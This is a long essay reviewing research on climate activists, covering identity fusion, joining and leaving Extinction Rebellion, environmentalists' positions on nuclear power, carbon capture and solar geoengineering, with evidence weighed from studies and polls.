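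*Scientists as activists* (Finnerty, 2026) followed this with an ethnography. Finnerty spent two years observing and taking part in Scientists for Extinction Rebellion, a mainly British network of about 400 people who often protest in lab coats. In April 2022, some of them glued themselves to the windows of a government department and pasted scientific papers to the building, and police arrested eight.

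He found that the lab coats and the company of other scientists made it easier for newcomers to join. Over time, members came to see activism as part of being a scientist, and their moral conviction grew. Furlong and Vignoles put moral conviction at the start of their first path, but the two findings are compatible, since people may join a protest out of moral conviction and come away with more of it. Members generally became more willing to take risks as they gained experience, though they still weighed their careers, personal circumstances and the ethics of an action.

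Finnerty was an active member of the network, which gave him access an outsider might not have had. He acknowledges that it also gave him a stake in the results. In his doctoral research, he looked for evidence against his own views and asked colleagues outside the movement to review his analysis.

### Staying and leaving

For *Remaining in or leaving climate activism*, Eklöf, Vestergren and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people about their time in Extinction Rebellion Sweden. Thirteen had been active for at least a year, and thirteen had left at least a year earlier. Eighteen of the 26 had taken roles in which they were willing to break the law.

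Friendships, moral conviction and a long view of what protest can achieve helped people stay in Extinction Rebellion, as did being in a group that accepted that members would sometimes do less. Other people struggled to fit in or find a clear role. The movement has no formal hierarchy, and some interviewees complained of unclear decisions and informal leaders. Quarrels, exhaustion, pressures outside activism and doubts about whether the protests worked also pushed people towards leaving.

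How much each of these mattered depended on why the person had joined. A campaigner who wants a new law this year will presumably take a failed protest harder than one who protests because she thinks staying at home would be wrong. However, the interviews rely on memory, and someone who left because he was exhausted may have since decided that the protests were pointless.

The people who left had been involved for an average of 1.4 years. Fusion theorists would not expect a strongly fused person to leave so soon, because they think fusion survives disappointment. Varmann and colleagues describe research in which Spaniards' average fusion with Spain fell after events such as a royal corruption scandal, but the people who had been most fused beforehand tended to remain so and were still willing to fight and die for the country.

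By this standard, most of the thirteen were probably never fused with Extinction Rebellion. Leaving a protest group is also much easier than giving up a national identity, such as being Spanish. Some may have been more attached to the cause than to the group, since three continued to work on climate change through party politics or journalism.

### Looking for a direct measure

A limited search of the web and PubMed, a mainly biomedical research database, found no study that measured identity fusion with a climate group or with nature. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* lists climate action as a subject of fusion research, but it cites work by Reinhardt and Whitehouse, whose climate experiment measured fusion with humanity among the general public.

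In that experiment, Reinhardt and Whitehouse (2025, *What kinds of speeches motivate climate action?*) showed the overlapping circles to 2,705 people in the United States, Britain and South Africa. Participants also decided how much of a possible £10 lottery prize they would give to a climate charity. Among those who answered before hearing a speech, people who chose the least overlap with humanity gave £2.08 on average, and people who chose the most gave £3.44. The correlation was only 0.14, so many people with low fusion gave more than people with high fusion.

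The other participants first watched one of four short speeches by Ralph Regenvanu, the climate minister of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. Each speech made a different appeal, to scientific evidence, the injustice of climate change, experiences that people everywhere share, or humanity's common ancestry. All four speeches increased fusion and donations. The ancestry speech increased fusion more than the others but raised no more money, so greater fusion may not be the reason people gave more. If a short speech can raise the score, the circles may also measure something milder than a lasting bond.

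Researchers usually measure people's bond with nature using other scales. *Do Radical Ideas Lead to Support for Radical Actions?* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports on 1,163 members of the British public. People were somewhat more likely to support radical environmental protest if they felt connected to all living things and thought other species had as much right to exist as humans. These beliefs explained only about 2% of the differences in support beyond what people's environmental behaviour explained.

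Researchers could measure fusion among climate protesters. *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* reports that many campaigners during the Brexit demonstrations of 2019 and 2020 were fused with their campaign groups, and it recommends studying other activists in the same way.

Such a study could also show whether moral conviction predicts how much activists would give up for the movement. In one study in *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, which included people on both sides of the abortion debate, only fusion predicted willingness to sacrifice oneself. If climate activists are similar, a survey of their moral convictions would not identify those willing to give up the most.

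### Does strong identification close people's minds?

Someone who is willing to go to prison for a movement can still change their mind about nuclear power. The Extinction Rebellion surveys predict what people will do for the cause, and the interviews and ethnography describe how they join, stay and leave. None of these studies was designed to test how activists respond to good evidence against their position.

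There are reasons to expect some resistance. Eklöf and colleagues cite earlier research in which social ties helped activists maintain shared beliefs. They also cite findings that experienced activists tend to reinterpret the results of their actions more favourably, which helps them keep seeing themselves as activists. This reinterpretation is close to explaining away bad news, but it concerns the success of their own protests rather than climate science or policy. The favourable view may also be correct, for example if a blockade changed no law but brought in a hundred new members.

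The interviews suggest another way a movement could become more uniform. Doubts about impact contributed to people leaving Extinction Rebellion. If doubters leave and others stay, the remaining members will be more confident on average, even if no one has become less open-minded. A survey of current members would not show which of these had happened, which is a good reason to interview people who have left.

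Scientists who protest belong to both a profession that values doubt and a movement that wants urgent action. Finnerty notes that they may be uncomfortable with how confidently other activists present scientific evidence. He also reports that scientists who combine the two identities are often sceptical of purely technological solutions to climate change. They may have adopted this view from the movement or concluded from the evidence that technology will not be enough, and we can't tell which from a survey of their opinions.

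People who are strongly fused with their group can still trust outsiders. *Identity fusion can foster intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate* includes a study of 816 people in Bangsamoro, a region of the Philippines with turbulent relations between groups. Among people who saw another group positively, those more fused with their own group trusted the other group more. In the United States, Reinhardt and Whitehouse similarly found that a talk about common ancestry increased people's fusion with both humanity and supporters of the opposing party. Neither study tested whether people accepted unwelcome evidence, but they suggest that a fused activist's reaction to a report on reactor safety could depend on what she thinks of the people who wrote it.

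A direct test would measure identity fusion in a group of activists, then give some of them credible evidence against one of the movement's positions, from a source they trust, and give the others equally strong evidence for it. If fusion makes activists less open to opposing evidence, the most fused should change their views least when they receive it. If highly fused activists accept only the favourable evidence, they are biased, but if they barely react to either kind, they may have already read most of it.

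## Did commitment make environmentalists closed to evidence on nuclear power?

In March 1976, more than twenty groups in New Zealand, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, formed a coalition to oppose nuclear power and promote renewable energy. Few people outside science had heard of global warming then. New Zealand campaigners were also fighting nuclear weapons tests in the Pacific and visits by nuclear-armed ships. In *Nuclear*, Greenpeace's New Zealand branch still opposes nuclear weapons and nuclear power together as an "unacceptable risk".

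In Germany, protesters sat on railway tracks to stop trains carrying radioactive waste and marched against a planned power station at Brokdorf. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Atomkraft?*, a badge showing a sun and the slogan "Nuclear power? No thanks" has been a symbol of the Greens since the 1970s, and ending nuclear power was the party's founding aim. By the time the Greens made climate change their priority, many members had opposed reactors for most of their adult lives. A member who had blocked a waste train in her twenties would have to reconsider part of her own past before she could welcome a new reactor.

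Some opponents mainly fear a catastrophe. In April 2026, forty years after the Chornobyl disaster, Greenpeace argued that the danger was growing because Russia had attacked and occupied nuclear plants in Ukraine. Other opponents object to the way governments and companies impose nuclear power on people. In 2015, Makoma Lekalakala of EarthLife Africa and Liz McDaid, who works for a religious environmental group, took the South African government to court over a secret nuclear deal with Russia worth about $76 billion. They won, as Daily Maverick's *South Africa’s nuclear push at COP31 draws activist opposition and legal threats* (2026) reports. At COP31, the United Nations climate conference in Turkey in November 2026, the campaigner Rachita Gupta complained about uranium mining and nuclear projects on indigenous land (Chibundu, 2026, *COP31*).

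Evidence can answer one of these objections without affecting another. A reactor that could not melt down would ease much of the fear of catastrophe, but it would do nothing for a village that never agreed to a uranium mine. An open contract and a public vote might satisfy Lekalakala's complaint about secrecy without reassuring someone who fears accidents.

Neither objection has much to do with carbon. Daily Maverick reports that nuclear power accounts for about 12 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly the same as wind and far below gas (490 grams) or coal (820). Environmentalists therefore had to decide whether a technology they had fought for decades could help with climate change, which many of them had come to think was the greater danger.

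### The case against new reactors

In *6 reasons why nuclear energy is not the way* (2022), Greenpeace accepts that nuclear power's emissions are about as low as those of wind and solar. It argues that nuclear power is still a poor way to cut emissions because it costs too much and takes too long.

The cost argument uses levelised cost, which is the total lifetime cost of building and running a plant divided by the electricity it produces. Greenpeace gives $36 to $44 per megawatt-hour for solar, $29 to $56 for onshore wind and $112 to $189 for nuclear. At the midpoints of those ranges, a billion dollars buys 25 million megawatt-hours of solar power but fewer than 7 million of nuclear. If each megawatt-hour replaces the same amount of coal power, solar prevents nearly four times the emissions that nuclear does for the same money.

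This comparison favours solar because levelised cost leaves out what a country must spend on storage, power lines or other plants for when the sun is down. That extra cost is small when solar supplies little of a country's electricity, and it rises as solar supplies more. But the trend in levelised costs has also helped nuclear power's opponents. Greenpeace reports that over about a decade, these costs fell by 88% for large solar plants and 69% for wind, and rose by 23% for nuclear.

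Reactors that started up after 2009 took just under ten years to build on average, and coal and gas plants keep running in the meantime. Greenpeace also cites scenarios in which doubling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050 would cut greenhouse gas emissions by only about 4%. That would require 37 large new reactors every year, compared with at most ten a year in the previous decade. Some nuclear waste also stays highly radioactive for thousands of years.

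Campaigners still rely on these arguments. On 13 November 2026, 100 groups at COP31 rejected a pledge by some governments to triple nuclear capacity by 2050. FOE Japan's *Nuclear Power Is Not a Climate Solution; Instead, It Is a Problem!* (2026) lists their reasons, which include high costs, long construction times and injustice. Someone could accept all of these reasons and oppose every new reactor without treating any value as absolute.

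The answer depends largely on whether renewables can supply enough energy without nuclear power. In Greenpeace's *We don't need nuclear power to tackle climate change* (2021), the writer says he has kept an open mind for four decades and is still waiting to be proved wrong. He cites a Stanford collection of 56 peer-reviewed articles by 18 research groups that support the idea that renewables can supply all or nearly all of the energy people need. In Breakthrough Institute's *The Death of Anti-Nuclearism*, an advocate of nuclear power replies that energy scholars discredited the best-known study of this kind in 2017.

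If the Greenpeace author is right, refusing nuclear power does little harm to the climate. That conclusion is convenient for anyone with a protected value against nuclear power, but the author cites 56 articles to support it and so is at least not ignoring the research.

### What closing reactors cost Germany

Cost and delay are reasons not to build a reactor, but they are much weaker reasons to close one that is already running. Germany faced that choice after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011. An earlier government of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed to close every reactor by 2022, but Angela Merkel's centre-right government had given the newest ones more time. After Fukushima, an estimated 250,000 Germans protested. The government shut eight of the country's seventeen reactors almost immediately and went back to the 2022 deadline.

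Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They used hourly data from 2010 to 2017 to build a model that predicts how much electricity each plant produces, given demand, weather, fuel prices and other conditions, and ran it with and without the closures. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity. Germany's coal power output stayed roughly level over the period, so the extra coal was mainly coal the country would otherwise have stopped burning.

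In this first draft, the economists estimated that the closures cost $12 billion a year, with more than 70% of that coming from deaths caused by fossil fuel air pollution. The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), gave a lower range of €3 to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. The draft's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year therefore needs the same caution as its $12 billion figure. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) repeated that estimate of deaths.

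The result depends on several assumptions. In the draft, the economists assumed that a German reactor costs about $10 per megawatt-hour to keep running, a small fraction of Greenpeace's price for nuclear power. They also had to put a money value on each death, which some people would regard as a taboo trade-off. And they assumed that the phase-out did not affect how much wind and solar power Germany produced. A defender of the phase-out could object that Germany more than doubled its renewable capacity between 2010 and 2017, and that closing reactors may have encouraged investors to build some of it. If so, the study overstates the cost of the phase-out.

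How much weight to give a possible nuclear disaster is harder to settle. The economists compared the cost of the closures with estimates of the expected cost of accidents and waste, and concluded that policymakers could justify closing the reactors only by greatly overestimating the danger. Someone may accept their figures but still think a government should pay extra, up to some limit, to rule out a disaster that could empty a city.

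Support for the phase-out extended well beyond committed environmentalists. In a 2015 survey that Jarvis and colleagues cite, more than 81% of German residents supported it, a far larger share than has ever voted Green. These residents could not have been ignoring the economists' estimate, because it did not exist yet. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents, and that air pollution is harder to notice. Pollution that slightly shortens thousands of lives also gets less news coverage than a reactor explosion.

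### Climate concern and dread among the public

Sonnberger, Ruddat and colleagues (2021) studied whether people who worry about the climate see nuclear power as a way to help. *Climate concerned but anti-nuclear* draws on interviews with 4,048 members of the public in France, Germany, Norway and the UK in June 2016. Research councils in three of these countries and a German ministry helped pay for the survey, as did a cooperation agreement between the University of Bergen and the oil company Equinor.

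People who were more concerned about the climate had a lower opinion of nuclear power in all four countries. The correlations were small, from −0.09 in Norway to −0.22 in France, but they remained after the researchers controlled for political orientation, gender, age and education. Outside France, each extra point of climate concern on a five-point scale went with an opinion of nuclear power about 0.15 points lower, also out of five. The most worried Briton would therefore score only about 0.6 points below the least worried. Nationality mattered more, as 45% of people in the UK viewed nuclear power positively, compared with only 14% in Germany.

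The survey asked only one question about people's opinion of nuclear power and did not ask for their reasons. The measure of climate concern included questions about fear and outrage. People who are easily frightened by large, invisible dangers might therefore score high on climate concern and also dislike reactors, without holding an absolute value about either.

Sonnberger and colleagues also describe earlier British research in which people seemed willing to bargain. When researchers presented nuclear power to focus groups as a response to climate change, members of the public still disliked it but concluded that the country probably could not do without it. Another British study found more support when researchers described nuclear power as good for the climate, though people still preferred renewables.

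Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, tried to measure the effect of dread, or fear beyond what a danger's statistics would justify. They asked 1,226 Americans to design a mix of power sources that would cut carbon dioxide emissions. Half saw the names of the technologies, such as solar or nuclear, while the other half saw only figures for the risks. Dove and Clark report in *Public’s Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use* that both groups could see how many people had died in each technology's worst accident.

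People who saw the names gave nuclear power a share of the electricity mix 6.6 percentage points smaller than people who did not. Abdulla and colleagues estimate that dread leads people to choose 40% less nuclear electricity in 2050 than they otherwise would. If both figures describe the same choice, nuclear power's share fell from about 16.5% to 10%, so on average people wanted less of it but did not refuse it. Some people may still have chosen none at all, and they might hold an absolute value.

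The name "nuclear" could also change people's choices for reasons other than dread. People can infer from it that the plant will produce radioactive waste and has some connection with weapons, neither of which is included in a count of accident deaths. Others may remember a local project that ran years late. The 40% is therefore better read as reflecting everything the name brings to mind beyond the risk figures, probably including dread.

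*The Partisan Brain* (Nisbet, Cooper and Garrett, 2015) comes closer to testing how people respond to unwelcome facts. The researchers randomly assigned 1,500 American adults from an online panel to read accurate scientific statements on different topics, some of which divide the political parties (*Treating science as politics does no one any favors*, Social Science Space, 2015). Conservatives trusted science less after reading about climate change and evolution, and liberals trusted it less after reading about nuclear power and fracking (extracting gas by fracturing rock).

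Ohio State University's *Both Liberals, Conservatives Can Have Science Bias* (2015) reports the researchers' conclusion that the topic and the politics around it matter, and that neither liberals nor conservatives are closed to science by temperament. It also reports their warning against treating the two sides as equally wrong about everything. Most liberals are not environmental activists, so the experiment shows at most what to look for in activists. It measured trust in science, and a reader could trust scientists a little less and still learn more about reactors.

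### Environmentalists who changed their minds

Ia Aanstoot, a Swedish climate activist, began protesting outside her town hall at 13, following Greta Thunberg's example, and came to support nuclear power at 16. In 2023, aged 18, she launched "Dear Greenpeace", a campaign asking the organisation to drop what she called its "old-fashioned and unscientific opposition". ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Climate activist launches “Dear Greenpeace” campaign to support nuclear energy* (2023), published by a nuclear society, reports that she also asked to join a court case that Greenpeace planned to bring against the European Commission for classifying nuclear power as a sustainable investment. The environmental organisation RePlanet supported her.

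Aanstoot said she loved Greenpeace and that its lawsuit felt like a punch in the stomach. She evidently felt close to the movement while rejecting one of its oldest positions, which is presumably easier for people who joined to stop climate change and never marched against a reactor. WePlanet's *Dear Greenpeace*, the petition for her campaign, accuses Greenpeace of refusing to consider how circumstances have changed. Climate change has made low-carbon power more valuable since the 1970s, but renewables have also become far cheaper and war has reached nuclear plants, so an opponent can consider all these changes and still oppose nuclear power.

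The Finnish Greens began supporting nuclear power around 2022, saying that protecting the climate mattered more than ideology, Berliner Zeitung reports. The Green Party of England and Wales followed in October 2026. Its old policy counted nuclear power among industries that "can never be sustainable", according to journalist Chris Jarvis's *Green Party abandons opposition to nuclear power* (2026), and promised to phase it out alongside coal. Members voted at their conference to remove that promise, and World Nuclear News' *Green Party drops nuclear phase-out policy* (2026) reports that the party now lists nuclear among low-carbon energy sources.

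The Green party's new policy still puts wind and rooftop solar first and lets its politicians support new reactors case by case, according to nuclear-news' *Green party drops longstanding opposition to nuclear power* (2026). One would expect such a cautious policy from people who weigh costs and benefits and still have doubts.

The vote does not show how many individual Greens changed their minds. Jarvis (2026) notes in *Anti-Zionist and pro-nuclear* that the party has more than 200,000 members and five MPs, after years in which the media paid its conferences little attention. A party that grows quickly can drop an old position because newcomers outvote the people who held it.

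Some who did hold it were dismayed by the motion. The energy scholar Andrew Stirling called it "completely irrational" and asked why the party would abandon concerns that history had vindicated. In *Disastrous motion at Green Party Conference*, the blogger and energy researcher David Toke complains that the party has cut itself off from its roots in the campaign against nuclear weapons. He is appealing to the party's identity, but he also argues that new reactors are uneconomic and slow to build, and that Britain sets a bad example to countries that might want a bomb.

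An open letter from 39 campaigners and scientists, including the chief scientist of Greenpeace UK, focused on practical objections to nuclear power. The signatories called it "too slow, too hazardous, and too costly" and warned that reactors are vulnerable to military and cyber attack, according to nuclear-news' *Climate scientists and campaigners round on English Greens over nuclear U-turn* (2026). Other people can check most of these claims. If Britain built a reactor on time and within budget, for example, the signatories would have to rely on their other objections.

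### Diablo Canyon and the green groups

In 2016, a group of private organisations agreed that Diablo Canyon, a working nuclear plant on the Californian coast, should close. California's heavily Democratic legislature later voted almost unanimously to keep it open, with the governor's support. The Breakthrough Institute reports that supporters of the plant outnumbered environmentalists at public meetings, and that the state's environmental lobby was united in opposition. Friends of the Earth and the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, both went to court to enforce the 2016 agreement.

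So politicians and newer activists changed the policy, while the established groups held their position. The Environmental Working Group argued that keeping the plant open could cost as much as $45 billion over twenty years. According to the Breakthrough Institute, the group reached that figure by adding up everything customers would pay for the plant's electricity and assuming that replacement electricity would be free. If that is right, the cost argument was so poor that the group probably had other reasons for its opposition. But the Breakthrough Institute campaigns for nuclear power, and it offers no survey of opponents to support its broader claim that elite opposition comes from ideology and not from mistakes about radiation.

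Greenpeace also still opposes nuclear power. In June 2026, its Swiss branch projected a version of Munch's *The Scream* onto the parliament building while members debated whether to allow new nuclear plants again. Swissinfo's *‘The Scream’ projected onto Swiss parliament during nuclear debate* lists Greenpeace's objections as accidents, waste and dependence on uranium from countries such as Russia. In Germany, the anti-nuclear group .ausgestrahlt (2026) demands that nobody label nuclear power sustainable or climate-friendly. The anti-nuclear sun is still a symbol of the German Greens, Berliner Zeitung reports, despite the change in Finland and England.

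### Polls of environmentalists

Some polls suggest that people who call themselves environmentalists are much friendlier to nuclear power than these groups are. In May 2026, Bisconti Research asked 1,016 Americans whether they usually thought of themselves as environmentalists, and 19% answered "definitely". *Environmentalists' Opinions on Nuclear Energy* (Bisconti, 2026) reports that 85% of these people favoured nuclear energy, 49% of them strongly. It does not name a sponsor.

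The 19% amount to about 190 people, so the true figure could easily be five points higher or lower. They are also an unusual set of environmentalists, since about a fifth of Trump voters called themselves definite environmentalists, almost exactly the same share as among Harris voters. A hunter who cares about wetlands can honestly give that answer without ever attending a protest. The poll question was also about nuclear energy as "one of the ways" to provide electricity, which is easier to accept than a new reactor nearby.

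An earlier survey in eight countries offers more direct evidence about the movement because it identified people who said they were members or supporters of environmental groups. According to WePlanet's *Study finds strong public support for advanced nuclear energy, especially amongst environmentalists*, members of such groups supported advanced nuclear energy on balance in every country, but only 34% of German Greens supporters were in favour. WePlanet, which hosts the "Dear Greenpeace" petition, produced the survey with ClearPath, Third Way and the Potential Energy Coalition.

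Asking about "advanced" reactors may have made support look higher than it would be for today's plants, because people can imagine a new design without the faults of the old ones. But a person who would accept no reactor should reject an advanced one too, so if the figures are roughly right, most members of environmental groups in these countries do not hold an absolute value against nuclear power. The survey's sponsors also say nearly all the opposition came from about 15% of the population, who were older and "unmovable in their views". Some of these people may hold absolute values, but a poll cannot show that nothing would move them unless it offers them something to change their minds.

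These results are compatible with Sonnberger and colleagues' finding that people who are more concerned about the climate tend to have a lower opinion of nuclear power. They interviewed Europeans in 2016, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine drove up gas prices, and asked about nuclear power in general. They also measured worry about the climate rather than whether people called themselves environmentalists.

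### Absolute values, dread and ordinary disagreement

Nobody in these studies asked activists whether any benefit could justify running a reactor, so there is no direct count of how many hold protected values about nuclear power. The best evidence of such values is opposition to existing plants. Construction costs and delays are not reasons to shut a reactor that already works, so an activist who wants it shut even when keeping it open would let a coal plant close must have other reasons. Those reasons need not be absolute, though. Diablo Canyon is in an earthquake-prone region, and a campaigner who thinks the risk there is too high might accept a safer plant.

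Dread can produce the same refusal as an absolute value, and both make people slow to respond to accident statistics. But someone who dreads radiation may not mind a reactor on the other side of the world, while someone who believes it is wrong to leave radioactive waste to later generations will object wherever the reactor is built. Abdulla and colleagues' experiment shows that the name "nuclear" puts ordinary Americans off, but no comparable experiment on activists separates these two motives.

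Tetlock would expect a sacred value to make people angry with a colleague who questions it. *Why are climate activists so against nuclear?*, by dalewen, a China specialist who worked with international climate networks for more than a decade, describes such a reaction. Dalewen usually avoided giving an opinion on nuclear power in Europe and America, to avoid automatic rejection. At a climate meeting in Bonn in 2022, dalewen openly criticised Germany's nuclear phase-out, expecting a debate about cost and waste, but a longstanding colleague responded with anger and political arguments. This is one person's account of one quarrel, and Germany's energy crisis that year may also explain the anger.

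The account also suggests why the movement may look more united than it is. If supporters of nuclear power keep quiet at meetings, their colleagues will think everyone opposes it, and the next person with doubts will have even more reason to keep quiet. A group could then keep publicly opposing nuclear power after many of its members had changed their minds, even though none of those members had been closed to the evidence.

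Distrust explains some opposition to nuclear power better than dread or a sacred value does. Lekalakala had good reason to doubt what the South African government told her about nuclear power, because a court had found its nuclear deal unlawful.

For new reactors, ordinary disagreement about cost and speed can explain much of the organised opposition, and the opponents' case has in some ways grown stronger as solar and wind have become cheaper. Commitment probably did more to shape opinion on existing reactors, where the German estimates suggest that closures caused deaths and the established groups have changed their positions least. Even on existing reactors, a party can change its position, as the English Greens did when they removed the "never" they had written into their policy.

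## How have climate activists judged carbon capture and geoengineering?

Between 2009 and 2011, Olaf Corry and David Reiner held workshops on carbon capture and storage at Europe's Climate Camps, where campaigners met to learn from each other and take direct action against coal power stations, airports and banks. Carbon capture and storage means catching the carbon dioxide from a source such as a power station and burying it deep underground. Corry and Reiner (2021) explain in *Protests and Policies* that they chose the topic partly because it was new, whereas campaigners had held their positions on nuclear power for decades. Carbon capture also has hardly any purpose except to protect the climate, so campaigners' views on it show what people who worry a great deal about the climate will accept for its sake.

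### Workshops at the Climate Camps

Corry and Reiner approached nine camps. Two refused and two did not reply, but five agreed to take part, in Wales, Switzerland, Sweden, Germany and Scotland. At four of the five, an expert explained how companies would capture, transport and store carbon dioxide, and the campers then discussed the technology. The researchers ran similar workshops at Green Party conferences in Edinburgh and Cardiff to compare activists outside the political system with those inside it. Altogether, 75 campers and 101 party activists returned surveys.

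Participants answered surveys before and after the workshop, but Corry and Reiner do not report a comparison of the two. Their results therefore show what activists thought of a disputed technology, but not how far the expert's talk about it changed their views.

The respondents were not a random sample of activists. At two of the camps and at both conferences, they had chosen this workshop over other sessions, so it may have attracted people who already had strong views on technology. About 15% of attendees did not return a survey. Many campers correctly suspected that police had infiltrated the camps, and a government agency in Australia, a country known for its coal, funded the research. According to *Summary Report of the 2nd IEAGHG Social Research Network Meeting* (Camps, 2011), some saw Corry as a representative of coal. The completed surveys suggested that campers trusted the researchers,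 but those who distrusted them had not returned theirs.

### What the activists knew

Only 10% of the campers and 1% of the Greens had never heard of carbon capture, compared with 64% of British adults at the time. To test both groups' understanding, Corry and Reiner asked which of several environmental problems carbon capture could help with. The correct answer was only global warming, but 35% of the campers and 52% of the Greens wrongly thought it would help with at least one other problem, such as toxic waste.

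This test favours sceptics, because someone who thinks carbon capture is useless will correctly deny that it cleans rivers even if she knows nothing about how it works. About a third of the campers also said it could not reduce global warming, compared with 10% of the Greens. Only 13% of campers and 11% of Greens gave the fully correct answer, so by that stricter measure the two groups knew about the same amount. Corry and Reiner think many of those who denied that it could reduce warming understood the technology but doubted that anyone would use it properly, in which case the test understates what they knew.

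The most radical activists did better still. Of those who said only radical social change could solve global warming, 51% showed a basic understanding of carbon capture, compared with 34% of those who gave technology some role and 38% of those who gave it a leading one. Radicals may have benefited from the same quirk in the test, since they presumably had more doubts about the technology. Even so, the results don't fit the idea that protesters are too focused on belonging to a movement to study policy. Almost 70% of the campers had a degree, and 44% worked on environmental issues in some way.

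About four in five campers trusted university scientists as a source of information, while more than nine in ten distrusted energy companies.

### Coal and biomass

Corry and Reiner asked whether people would use carbon capture with coal and whether they would use it with biomass, such as wood or crop waste. Plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, so burning them in a power station and burying the gas can leave less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere than before.

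| Would use carbon capture | Campers, with coal | Greens, with coal | Campers, with biomass | Greens, with biomass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or probably | 10% | 20% | 35% | 32% |
| Not sure | 21% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Probably not | 22% | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| Definitely not | 46% | 24% | 18% | 10% |

The pipelines, the underground store and the risk of a leak would be much the same with coal as with biomass. Yet at least three in five of the campers who ruled out carbon capture with coal did not rule it out with biomass, so most of them can't have held an absolute value against burying carbon dioxide. They may have held one against anything that keeps coal burning, which would also explain their answers. Corry and Reiner did not ask whether any benefit could be great enough to change a refusal, so it's impossible to tell from their survey whether a refusal reflected a protected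 value or a firm opinion.

The answers on biomass might be less favourable today. Campaigners have since objected that growing so much fuel would take land from food crops, and that the promise of removing carbon later gives governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels.

In an interview with Visser and Raphaely in *Perspectives on carbon capture and storage*, Reiner suggested that people who take part in party politics are more willing to accept trade-offs. The figures for coal support him, although the size of the gap between campers and Greens is uncertain. In the interview, he said that 84% of campers and 40% of Greens would definitely or probably not use carbon capture with coal, but the figures in the later paper are 68% and 49%. The two groups gave nearly the same answers about biomass, so the campers could accept a trade-off when it served a purpose they shared.

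### The fear of prolonging fossil fuels

When asked for their main concern about carbon capture, 45% of campers chose that it would prolong the use of fossil fuels, which is a form of mitigation deterrence. Another 34% chose direct risks to health and safety, such as leaks. One participant compared carbon capture to "staying in a violent relationship because you have to pay the rent". Others thought it would arrive too late.

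Whether the worry is justified depends largely on whether anyone builds the equipment. Suppose a coal plant emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and is due to close in ten years, after emitting another 50 million tonnes. With equipment that captures 90% of its emissions, the plant could run for a hundred years before emitting that much. But if the owner wins ten extra years by promising to install the equipment and never does, the plant will emit 100 million tonnes instead of 50 million.

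The campers had some reason to expect the second outcome. When the University of Cambridge summarised the research, no power plant anywhere captured carbon on a commercial scale. According to the same summary, many strident activists would support carbon capture, or at least not oppose it, under certain conditions. Evidence could therefore have changed many of these activists' minds, but only evidence about companies and governments, such as a binding date for closing any plant without the equipment. Reiner found that official communication about carbon capture mostly explained the engineering.

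He also noticed that carbon capture divided activists in a way that wind and solar power did not. People support renewable energy for many reasons, so someone who wants to end capitalism and someone who only wants lower emissions can campaign for it together. Carbon capture forces them to say whether ending capitalism or lowering emissions matters more. Reiner told Visser and Raphaely that disagreements about goals eventually led the Climate Camps to disband.

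Established environmental groups have also disagreed about carbon capture. An early plan to store carbon dioxide in the ocean moved from Hawaii to Norway, where the sponsors gave it up after Greenpeace campaigned against it. But The Conversation's *Carbon capture and storage is becoming a green strategy* reports that in 2012 an international network of environmental groups was arguing for carbon capture, and that WWF wanted it on existing power stations. Writing on behalf of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a large American group, Savitz, DiStefano and colleagues went further in *Environmental Leadership Can Shape the Future of Carbon Removal* (September 2026). They argued that there is no longer a plausible route to a stable climate without removing carbon dioxide from the air, and that environmentalists must press for companies to do it responsibly.

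### How reflecting sunlight would work

Solar geoengineering cools the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, without removing carbon dioxide from the air. The best-known method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would carry sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of atmosphere above the weather, where it would turn into tiny droplets that scatter sunlight.

Volcanic eruptions have shown that sulphur dioxide in the atmosphere cools the planet. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released about 22 million tons of it in 1991, and average global temperature fell by more than 1°F (about 0.6°C) for nearly two years, according to BGR's *Study Shows That Launching Anti-Solar Spray Into Space Might Solve Heat Waves*. The article also describes simulations by Lala Kounta's team at Michigan State University and elsewhere, in which releasing up to 11 million tons a year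 made marine heatwaves 25% less intense. Releasing up to 22 million tons a year, roughly equal to an annual Pinatubo eruption, made them 75% less intense. The oceans would still absorb carbon dioxide and become more acidic.

Droplets in the lower atmosphere fall as acid rain within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere they last 12 to 18 months (Roberts, 2026, *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*). That is why a fairly small amount of sulphur could cool the planet so much, and also why stopping would be dangerous. If governments used aerosols to offset a degree of warming while carbon dioxide continued to build up, they would have to keep the aircraft flying for as long as the carbon dioxide remained. If a war or financial crisis stopped the flights, most of that degree would return within a few years, leaving farmers and wildlife far less time to adapt than if the warming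 had come gradually.

Opponents also fear damage to the ozone layer, changes in rainfall and conflict between countries over who controls the temperature. Roberts reports that scientists' estimates for some of the basic physics of aerosols still differ by a factor of two. Many people also dislike the idea of interfering with the sky.

### Which objections could evidence answer?

Researchers can study ozone and rainfall directly, and they could test their models against the next large volcanic eruption. They can also estimate the danger of stopping suddenly, which would be smaller if several countries kept their own aircraft and could take over from each other. Someone who opposes aerosols only for these reasons should become less opposed if the results are reassuring and more opposed if they are not.

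Some questions about control are also open to evidence, because they concern how people will behave. A researcher quoted in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) finds it unlikely that a single country or a billionaire would start spraying alone, which is a common fear. On the other hand, *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) argues that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue these technologies for strategic advantage, while rules lag behind.

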